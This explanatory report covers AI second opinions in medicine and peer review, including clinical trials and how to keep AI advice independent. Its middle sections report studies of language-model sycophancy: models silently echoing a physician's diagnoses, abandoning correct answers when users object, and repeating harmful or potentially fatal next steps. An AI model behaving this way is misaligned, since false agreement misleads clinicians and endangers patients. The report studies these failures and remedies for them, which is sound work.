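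The timing of the answers is another reason to doubt that the recommendation contributed to the result. Participants chose most of their final answers while the voice was still speaking, before any recommendation appeared. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in cases that later showed a recommendation and 55% of the time in cases with only a summary, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Some of this gap may arise because the early group excludes people who later changed their answers, but few did. After a correct recommendation appeared, participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of 306 decisions.

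In about a third of the decisions, participants had already moved on to the next case when the recommendation was due. An AI can analyse a finished scan before the radiologist opens it, but in a resuscitation room it gets information at the same time as the team or later. If it waits until it has enough to give good advice, the doctors may have already decided. Most participants who used the recommendations used them to check a decision they had already made. Some welcomed this, including an emergency physician who said that even a wrong recommendation was useful because it "forces me to stop and think", but a surgeon found it "discomfiting" to be contradicted. Twelve of the 35 said they had ignored the recommendations altogether.

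## Second opinions: advice after the human decision

In the trauma simulations, most clinicians who used the AI's recommendations did so to check a decision they had already made. A second-opinion tool turns this habit into a procedure in which a person judges the case, records a decision, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or revises the decision.

Recording a decision first makes the person examine the whole case before the AI's answer can draw their attention to one part of it. It also preserves their original judgement, which is hard to reconstruct once they have seen another answer. Unlike concurrent advice, this lets a hospital compare first and final decisions to count how often the advice corrected an error and how often it caused one.

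### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists used this procedure before AI advice, in experiments where one participant, the "judge", answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then gives a final one. The weight of advice, the measure that Rosbach and colleagues used with pathologists, comes from this judge-advisor research. In *Advice taking in decision making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger found that judges gave their own opinions more weight than the adviser's. In many such experiments the weight of advice is about 0.3, although 0.5 would be best if judge and adviser were equally accurate. Answering first therefore protects independent judgement partly by making people reluctant to change their answers.

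Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people online to make meals healthier by swapping an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer before they saw it, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. These three designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong suggestions, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. The main result combines the three designs, so it does not show how much answering first helps on its own.

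### Does the order matter?

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested the order of human judgment and AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Radiologists who recorded provisional findings before they saw the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. Recording findings first did not make the task take longer.

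Agreeing less often is an advantage only if the AI is usually wrong when it disagrees with the person. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. If the radiologist switches to the AI's answer 60% of the time, regardless of who is right, 54 of the final answers will be correct. If recording an answer first lowers the switching rate to 40%, only 46 will be correct. With an AI that is right on just 30 of the 100, the same drop in switching raises the number of correct answers from 46 to 54. Recording first can still help when the AI is usually right, but only if it also makes people better at telling good advice from bad.

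The main trial with physicians used a fairly strong AI, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases taken from real patients. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

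Physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and could read its analysis before they wrote their own. Those in the AI-second group first wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis and decided whether to revise. Both groups could also see a summary of where the physician and the AI agreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

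| Condition | Mean score | Whose answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | The first answers of the 43 physicians in the AI-second group |
| AI second | 82% | The final answers of the same 43 physicians |
| AI first | 85% | The final answers of the other 27 physicians |
| AI alone | 87% | A sample of 30 analyses that the AI wrote in the AI-first group |

Participants who saw the AI's advice before making their own decision scored 3 percentage points higher than those who saw it afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so the result does not show that the order is unimportant.

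The overall score also gives little weight to the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. They account for only 4 of the 19 points for each case, and the other 15 are for the possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them. On those 4 points, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% is the average of the AI-second group's answers before the physicians saw the advice, so the rise to 82% includes anything they would have gained from reconsidering the case on their own. Comparing the AI-first group's result with the 75% avoids this problem, but the two figures come from different physicians.

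The paper also gives two scores for the AI alone, 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The 90% is probably a median, since the median in the discussion is 89.5%. The physicians' scores are means, so the fairer comparison is with 87%, which neither group of physicians exceeded.

The second opinion sometimes made the physicians' answers worse. After they saw it, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of all cases. The gains were also larger than the losses, totaling 102 points against 13, and in eight cases the physicians went from no points to full marks. The second opinion therefore helped on average, but a hospital would want to know what changed in those 12 cases, since one lost point could mean a less useful test or a less accurate diagnosis.

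An earlier trial using the same written cases had a much less encouraging result. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), which Dai and Singh cite, 25 physicians could consult GPT-4 however they liked and 25 could not. The median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues plausibly credit their better result, two years later, to the structure of their system, which gave every physician a full analysis of the case rather than only what they asked for, as an ordinary chatbot does. But the physicians in the later trial also had more experience with AI, with about 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one.

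### A second opinion that repeated the first

The AI-second group may have done worse on the final decisions because the second opinion was not independent. The physicians had pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to disregard those answers but did not always do so.

After the trial, Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. In 14 of the AI-second cases (48%), all three of the physician's diagnoses also appeared in the AI's analysis. In the AI-first group, where the model had only the case to work from, this happened in one case (3%). For the next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small, but the difference in diagnoses is unlikely to be due to chance.

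Language models tend to agree with their users. This is most dangerous when the physician is wrong, because the agreement looks like independent confirmation. Almost all the physicians in both groups said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

The trial therefore compared an independent AI that went first with a partly dependent AI that went second. In one group the physicians could see the AI's answers before they wrote their own, and in the other the AI received the physicians' answers. No group worked in parallel, but some press accounts reported that the winner was a third arrangement, in which the physician and the AI work in parallel and then compare their answers. The paper's abstract is easy to read this way because it describes independent assessments followed by a synthesis.

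Parallel analysis would be easy to arrange. The software could analyse the case alone and withhold its result until the physician had answered, much as breast screening programmes keep an AI reader's result separate from the radiologist's. The low overlap in the AI-first cases suggests that this would give physicians more new ideas to consider, but no one has tested whether they would use those ideas well.

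### AI Consult: checking the notes during a visit

Two large tests of second opinions took place in live care, with patients waiting for an answer, rather than on written cases. Both were at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years plus a supervised internship and often work without a specialist to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o inside the electronic patient record. It commented on what the officer had already written, as a second opinion does, but interrupted only when it found a serious problem, as an alert does.

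*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. In the first version, officers had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The developers then considered running the check automatically when an officer sent a patient to the laboratory or the pharmacy. But by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. In the final version, the check runs each time the officer leaves one of five parts of the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The advice arrives in under three seconds on average, after the officer has made a judgement but usually before anyone has acted on it.

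| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up window | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

Penda set the threshold between the colours with written definitions and examples in the model's instructions rather than a number, and revised these when officers received too many warnings. Missing vital signs lead to a red warning, because an examination without them is incomplete. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history also led to red warnings. Many of these were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the officers' way of working too much, so Penda relaxed the rule.

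The green tick shows officers that the AI has checked an entry, which an ordinary alert system does not. Without the tick, officers who saw no warning waited in case one was coming.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic to receive AI Consult, while the software ran silently for the others. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

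After a month of getting used to the tool, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not. In the study, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. The panel therefore still found errors in much of the care given with the tool, although two physicians who rated the same visit agreed about errors only somewhat more often than chance.

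The raters also judged only what the officers had written. AI Consult encourages fuller notes, and by the end of the study officers with the tool wrote notes that were about a fifth longer. Part of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

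Installing the tool did not at first reduce unresolved warnings. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as in the silent group, where nobody could see the warnings. The fall in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, which chance could explain. Penda made the tool faster and more reliable, appointed a respected officer at each clinic to coach colleagues, and told officers how their own rate compared with others'. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the silent group.

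Officers also seem to have learned from the warnings. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which any part of the record was red on the AI's first check fell from 45% to 35%, but it did not fall among the others. Some of this drop may come from officers learning what to write in the notes to avoid a red warning. Still, a screening tool cannot offer this benefit, because people learn little from cases they never see.

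### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI Consult improved patient outcomes at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a harmful error and death.

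Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% in the control group (94 of 4,654). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but it probably arose because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly over the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. If the tool was more common at clinics where treatment fails more often, the AI group could have a higher overall failure rate even if the tool helped at every clinic. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

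| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,200 (2.6%) | 18 of 1,200 (1.5%) |

In this example, the tool lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but the totals make it look harmful. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. A few officers with unusually many failures could have had a similar effect, and the adjustment allows for that too. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it does not establish a benefit, because the interval includes the possibility of no effect. In absolute terms, the estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

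Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A reader would not guess from this adjusted figure that the AI group had more failures in total. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates in the article that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The actual trial could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes.

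The new trial began in the same chain of clinics four days after the earlier study ended. Some officers in the control group had therefore probably used AI Consult before. They may have kept the habits they learned from it, which would make the tool's effect look smaller.

The trial confirmed that the tool improves the records. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when officers had the tool. But officers with and without it did about equally well at prescribing antibiotics correctly, treating high blood pressure and recognising malnutrition, so good ratings for notes are a weak substitute for evidence about patients.

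### What officers did with the red warnings

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings. They rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%.

| Officer's response to the advice | Share of 1,000 red warnings |
|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it in part | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

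The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Typically, the problem was that the officer saw good advice and acted on only some of it. Ignored warnings cannot account for most of the unjustified responses. Even if the panel faulted every officer who ignored the advice and every officer who followed it fully, it must also have faulted at least 289 of the 573 partial responses.

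Most of GPT-4o's advice was already sound, so a newer model would not have solved this problem, though its advice would probably have been better. The trial's design also made it easy to do too little. Officers had to look at a red warning but could then continue without changing anything, and Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow it. However, that freedom also allowed officers to reject unsafe advice.

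Michigan Public reported a case where the tool worked as intended. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow warning about his raised heart rate and suggested that Njeri check his heart. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The AI had no information that Njeri lacked, since the heart rate was already in the record, but it flagged a number that Njeri had overlooked.

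### Feedback on finished peer reviews

A trial at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, tested a different kind of second opinion, in which the AI criticises a person's work without giving its own verdict. ICLR received 11,603 papers for its 2025 meeting. Volunteer researchers review the papers, and authors often complain that the reviews are vague.

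In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 peer reviews for AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system could send private comments on passages that were vague, rude or based on a misreading of the paper. The system used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and did not see the reviewer's scores. Automatic checks blocked low-quality comments. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments.

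Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the tool's effect, because the system sent no feedback on reviews that were already good. Of all the reviews selected for feedback, including those that received none, reviewers updated at least 22.4%, still more than twice the control rate.

Reviewers adopted only about 18% of the suggestions. Being selected for feedback lengthened reviews by an average of 14 words. Two researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had drawn these 100 reviews from those where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result doesn't describe the typical review.

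The feedback changed the wording of reviews more than the reviewers' judgement. Reviewers who received it did not raise or lower their scores more on average than other reviewers, and it had no significant effect on which papers the conference accepted. This is partly by design, since the system mostly asked for more detail and seldom said that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper. Even when it did, the reviewer might not drop the point. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the AI model Llama. When the feedback pointed to a table with those results, the reviewer changed the question to one about a newer Llama and a different dataset.

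In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed some of the reviewers, who welcomed help with clarity but resisted comments that challenged their authority to evaluate the paper. An AI that only criticises the writing therefore meets less resistance. It also gives the person no competing verdict to accept uncritically, but it will seldom correct a wrong decision.

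### When a second opinion is worth the time

A second opinion is most useful when a miss has serious consequences. In Dai and Singh's example, it halved missed diagnoses at a base rate of 0.50 but led to many more unnecessary treatments. The trade-off was better in live use in Germany's PRAIM study, because about one in eleven of its safety-net prompts concerned a woman who had cancer. If misses have minor consequences and false alarms have serious ones, the extra flags may do more harm than good.

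The person also needs time to reconsider. Conference reviewers had days, and those who submitted early were more likely to revise than those who submitted close to the deadline. An officer at Penda had the few minutes before the patient left the room, and a trauma team often has no time to reconsider.

The AI's errors must also differ from the person's, or it will approve the same mistakes. AI Consult could flag a heart rate that Njeri had overlooked, but not a symptom that an officer had never asked about. In three of the twelve patient safety reports that Korom and colleagues reviewed, the AI could not have helped because the officer had not recorded the necessary detail or the patient had left too early. A tool that reads test results or scans directly is more likely to catch such errors than one that reads only the person's notes. If the tool receives the person's conclusion before it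 produces its own, as in Everett's trial, their errors become more alike.

A tool that raises many false alarms can still be useful as a second opinion if the person using it can recognise them. Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a test at Duke University of software that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. The software helped expert radiologists find these subtle signs but often mistook harmless blurs for them. The Duke team concluded that radiologists should first read the scan carefully and then use the software as a second opinion.

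The main drawback of a second opinion is the extra time it takes, because a person still has to judge every case, then read the advice and think again. In Everett's trial, physicians spent 688 seconds on a case when the AI's advice came second and 631 when it came first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

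The time the tool added to visits in Kenya is less certain. In the 2025 study, officers spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. At that pace, an officer who was busy all day would see about a fifth fewer patients, which could cancel the benefit at a clinic with a long queue. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, perhaps because the officers had become used to the tool. The software cost about four cents per patient, less than the clinics saved on antibiotics.

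A hospital can save time by showing the second opinion only when it differs from the first. PRAIM's safety net worked in much the same way, so most examinations took no extra time. This works only if the AI reaches its conclusion without seeing the radiologist's. If it tends to repeat the radiologist's answer, it will miss the cases that most need a second look.

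## Keeping the AI's second opinion independent

A second opinion adds information only if it could have differed from the first. Suppose a physician and an AI each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The table shows what happens if the AI sees the physician's answer and sometimes copies it, whether right or wrong.

| Share of cases in which the AI copies | Physician's errors that the AI contradicts, per 1,000 cases | Chance that the answer is right when both agree |
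|---|---|---|
| None | 160 of 200 | 94% |
| Half | 80 of 200 | 86% |
| All | 0 of 200 | 80% |

The AI is right 80% of the time in every row, so its accuracy does not reveal the copying. A physician who assumes the first row applies when the second does will miss half of the corrections and trust the AI's agreement too much.

### Open agreement and silent echo

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a language model's tendency to side with its user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms, including openly endorsing the user's view, leaving out an awkward caveat, matching the user's confidence, and dropping a sound position when the user objects.

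People may be able to discount some of an AI's slant toward their own view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make economic choices, such as how to invest or how much to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they had chatted than if they had not. One explanation is that users expected the slant and discounted it.

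A slant in the AI's opinion is harder to discount when the physician cannot see it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) describe a silent echo, in which the model lists the physician's diagnoses as if it had reached them by its own analysis. This probably happened in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the AI's analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses far more often when the model had seen them.

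An AI can echo a user's opinion for reasons other than flattery. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a false claim by the user to factual questions. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The claim shifted the answers about equally in both cases, and the same claim from an apparently credible source shifted them even more. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that small models already lean towards a claim in the prompt after their initial training on text. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects mostly appears later, when developers train the models to act as assistants, even before any training on human preferences. A model trained not to flatter users could therefore still repeat their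 claims.

### The test with 61 published cases

Lopez and colleagues measured the echo with 61 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before it answered. Each configuration listed possible diagnoses and next steps under three conditions, with 20 runs per case in each:

- The model saw only the case.
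- It also saw an expert's list, which included the correct diagnosis and suitable next steps.
- It saw a misleading list instead, without the correct diagnosis and with next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose.

The model was instructed to analyse the case itself and not to mimic the clinician. Even so, the share of its answers that included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5% when it was given the expert's list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The lower figures are the overlap without the list, since a model and an expert often reach the same conclusions.

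After expert input, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. The gain ranged from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning to 44.2 for a version of Qwen3. After misleading input, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

Part of the gain comes from models repeating the expert's list. That list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model that copied all of it would have had a perfect score. All 21 configurations also put the correct diagnosis first more often, which takes more than copying, but choosing from an expert's short list is easier than producing one. The gain is also of little use to a physician who already has the correct diagnosis on the list.

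The loss matters more because it occurs when the physician has missed the diagnosis. GPT-5 without extra reasoning named the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs on its own and 65.1% after seeing the misleading list. It would still have given most of these physicians the correct diagnosis, but about one in seven of the correct second opinions it could have given were lost.

Clinicians also rated how harmful 246 of the misleading next steps could be. The table shows how many of these steps the models repeated in at least one of the 20 runs.

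| Worst likely harm | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | Mean of all 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 59% | 39% | 58% |
| Moderate | 88% | 48% | 34% | 55% |
| Severe | 90% | 38% | 31% | 41% |
| Death | 78% | 26% | 11% | 32% |

Most models repeated the more dangerous steps less often, but GPT-4o repeated them about as often as the less dangerous ones. A physician who asks once would see far fewer of these steps than the table suggests. In a single answer, GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps was 34.2 percentage points higher than when it worked alone, and Gemini 3 Pro's was at most 0.5 points higher.

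### Newer models and other kinds of work

Most of these models now have successors, but the problem remains. Shapira and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions. When the user suggested a different answer from the model's own, Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Opus 5 21% of the time. A buyer therefore cannot infer a model's independence from its release date or maker.

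The effect also occurs in other fields. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers added a wrong answer to probability exercises as the user's "take". Performance fell by 7% to 11% with two kinds of justification, and by 34% when the justification came from a model that had actually made the same mistake. Models may therefore be more likely to adopt a well-argued error than a careless one.

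In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to give a second opinion on 222 marketing messages that an older classifier had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it did not see the old label, but only 11.3% when it did. Telling it only that this was a second attempt made almost no difference.

### Letting the model answer first

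The surest remedy is to have the model answer before it sees the user's view. In one condition of the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, the model saw only the case, so a misleading list could not harm its answer. This approach gives up the gain from expert input, though the physician already has much of it, and the model needs a second run if it is to respond to the physician's view later.

The notes can still reflect the physician's conclusion even when it is hidden from the model. *CLIMB* (2026) tested models on patients with two illnesses at once. GPT-5.6 found the illness whose signs came up first in the consultation about twice as often as the other. A physician who suspects pneumonia may well note the cough first, and that order could steer the model even if the word "pneumonia" never appears.

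The wording of a case can also affect the AI's opinion. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that 12 models were less accurate when patients told their own stories than when the same facts came in a clinical voice. Telling a model to ignore the voice helped less than having it restate the account neutrally before reasoning. A neutral restatement might also remove some of a physician's slant, but it adds a step and could omit an important detail.

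### Remedies when the model has seen the user's view

More reasoning at run time helps some models resist misleading input. It reduced GPT-5's loss after such input from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, and Qwen3's from 11.7 to 3.9, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent improvement. Extra reasoning takes more time and computing power, and it can also make a model less likely to accept a valid correction. When Lopez and colleagues argued for a wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 kept its correct one 54.3% of the time without extra reasoning and 93.8% with high reasoning. But when they argued for the correct diagnosis against a wrong one, GPT-5 accepted it in only 26.3% of runs with high reasoning, down from 86.4% without extra reasoning.

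Telling a model to be independent is unreliable. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic mostly left their sycophancy unchanged and made it worse in some models. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) had more success turning the user's statements into questions before the model answered. In a clinic, "I think this is appendicitis" would become "Is this appendicitis?" This takes little effort, but the question still reveals which diagnosis the physician has in mind.

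Lopez and colleagues also told the model that the user was unsure, by adding a statement of low confidence to the clinician's notes, describing the user as inexperienced, or both. All three versions removed the loss from misleading input in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and either removed it or turned it into a small gain in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models kept the benefit of expert input.

These prompts also reduced the harmful steps that recurred in more than half of the runs. Averaged over the three models, the share fell from 23.2% to 2.8% for mild harm and from 7.7% to 0.5% for severe harm. The prompts reduced potentially fatal steps much less. With one version, GPT-5 repeated 14 of the 27 potentially fatal steps at least once, up from 11, although chance could explain such a small change.

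The extra sentence adds almost no processing time, but software that added it to every case would hide the difference between a confident physician and a doubtful one. Expressing doubt can also make a model more likely to agree. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models, including recent ones, to confirm everyday choices such as a cat's name. They agreed 27 percentage points more often when the user's statement ended in "maybe?" than when it ended in "right?". A tentative claim is easier to accept, but the sentence in the medical test cast doubt on the clinician's whole reasoning. A hospital should therefore test the exact wording on the model it uses.

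The last remedy is to run the model many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. On average, 5.3% of the potentially fatal steps passed this filter, while 32.1% appeared in at least one of the 20 runs. This comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because a physician would normally see only one run. A harmful step that appears in 60% of runs always passes the filter but is absent from 40% of single answers.

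The filter therefore removes occasional errors but not consistent ones. With GPT-4o, 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps still passed the filter. Twenty runs also use about 20 times as much computing as one, and the filter removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps.

### When the user knows more than the model

Hiding the physician's reasoning from the model can also hide facts about the patient. A physician may have felt a rigid abdomen or heard about a relative's illness but written down only the diagnosis these facts suggest. Without that diagnosis, the model's input contains no hint of them. The study by Lopez and colleagues cannot show how much this matters, because the expert's input consisted of diagnoses and next steps, with no new findings.

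Making a model less deferential to users can also make it less likely to accept answers from reliable sources. Opus 5 resisted users' suggestions better than Sonnet 5 did, but when a trustworthy source suggested an answer, Opus 5 changed its own only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off within single models, where prompts that reduced deference to the user also reduced deference to reliable sources.

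This is a good reason to show the model the physician's reasoning only after it has answered, and to separate findings from conclusions. "The abdomen is rigid" is evidence the model needs, while "probably appendicitis" is the judgement the second opinion is meant to check. The separation will never be perfect, because a physician's suspicions influence what they examine and record.

### Judge separately, compare, then discuss

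The following procedure keeps the first two judgements independent and still lets each side learn from the other:

1. The physician records the findings, and then a diagnosis and plan in a separate field.
2. The software sends the model only the findings and stores its answer, which the physician cannot see until their own is on record.
3. The software compares the two answers and shows the physician where they differ.
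4. The physician checks the differences, gives the model any missing facts and asks it to respond.
5. The physician decides, and the software keeps both first answers alongside the final one.

Storing the model's first answer is important because discussion may change it for bad reasons. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested five open models on medical questions. The models accepted a false claim in 2.5% of cases when it came with the question, but in 7.0% when the user raised it after a correct answer. The odds of accepting a claim raised after a correct answer were 2.6 times as high if the user claimed to be a physician rather than a layperson. In the test by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one.

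The model's first answer should also stay visible to it during the discussion. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a small Google model questions about the latitude of cities and then gave it advice. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Keeping the first answer visible makes the model steadier but not necessarily more accurate, so the physician should look for a new fact that justifies any change.

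Some evidence suggests that discussion after separate judgements improves the result. In *AI Consilium* (2026), Bokov, Panin and colleagues had AI models write independent opinions in the roles of different specialists, then review and combine them. The combined reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five criteria. However, they took more computing, an AI did the scoring, and no physician took part in the discussions. Bokov and colleagues warn that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. If the physician and the model still disagree, the software should record the disagreement, and in a high-risk case a second physician should arbitrate.

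## Matching the role to the user

Comparing two independent answers helps only if the user can tell which is better. An experienced specialist can often tell whether an AI's diagnosis is better than their own, but a patient with a bad headache usually can't. The best role therefore depends on what the user can check and which mistakes they tend to make.

### Specialists

Specialists can check most of what an AI tells them against the case itself. Their most likely errors are overlooking something and dismissing good advice. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors with PULSE, a medical language model that also searches the research literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders. Each doctor gave a first-choice diagnosis and three alternatives.

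| | First choice correct | Correct diagnosis among the four |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE alone | 57% | 79% |
| One senior specialist, no AI | 66% | 83% |
| Junior specialists, no AI | 35% | 58% |
| Residents (doctors in training), no AI | 23% | 31% |
| Five junior specialists, AI after their own diagnosis | 48–56% | 67–76% |
| Three junior specialists, AI alongside the case | 45–60% | Not given separately |
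| Three residents, AI alongside the case | 49–62% | 72–76% |

The senior specialist did slightly better than PULSE, though the gap could be due to chance. A specialist would probably also notice many of PULSE's mistakes. PULSE sometimes chose a rarer form of a disease without good evidence, and it tended to suggest cancer when there was a simpler explanation, such as high calcium caused by long immobility. However, Huang and colleagues did not test the senior specialist using PULSE, so the study does not show whether specialists benefit from it.

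Colonoscopy offers more evidence, although only for concurrent advice. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, some of which can turn into cancer, while the software marks suspicious spots on the live image. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. With the AI on, the seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of patients, up from 31.9%. The six experienced doctors found one in 26.7%, compared with 28.3% before. A German randomised trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, also found no benefit for highly experienced doctors.

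An American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies had a different result. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose regardless of the doctors' skill. The American and Norwegian doctors used the same brand of device, so the difference may lie in what the researchers counted. The Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 mm, and many of the extra adenomas doctors find with AI are tiny, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

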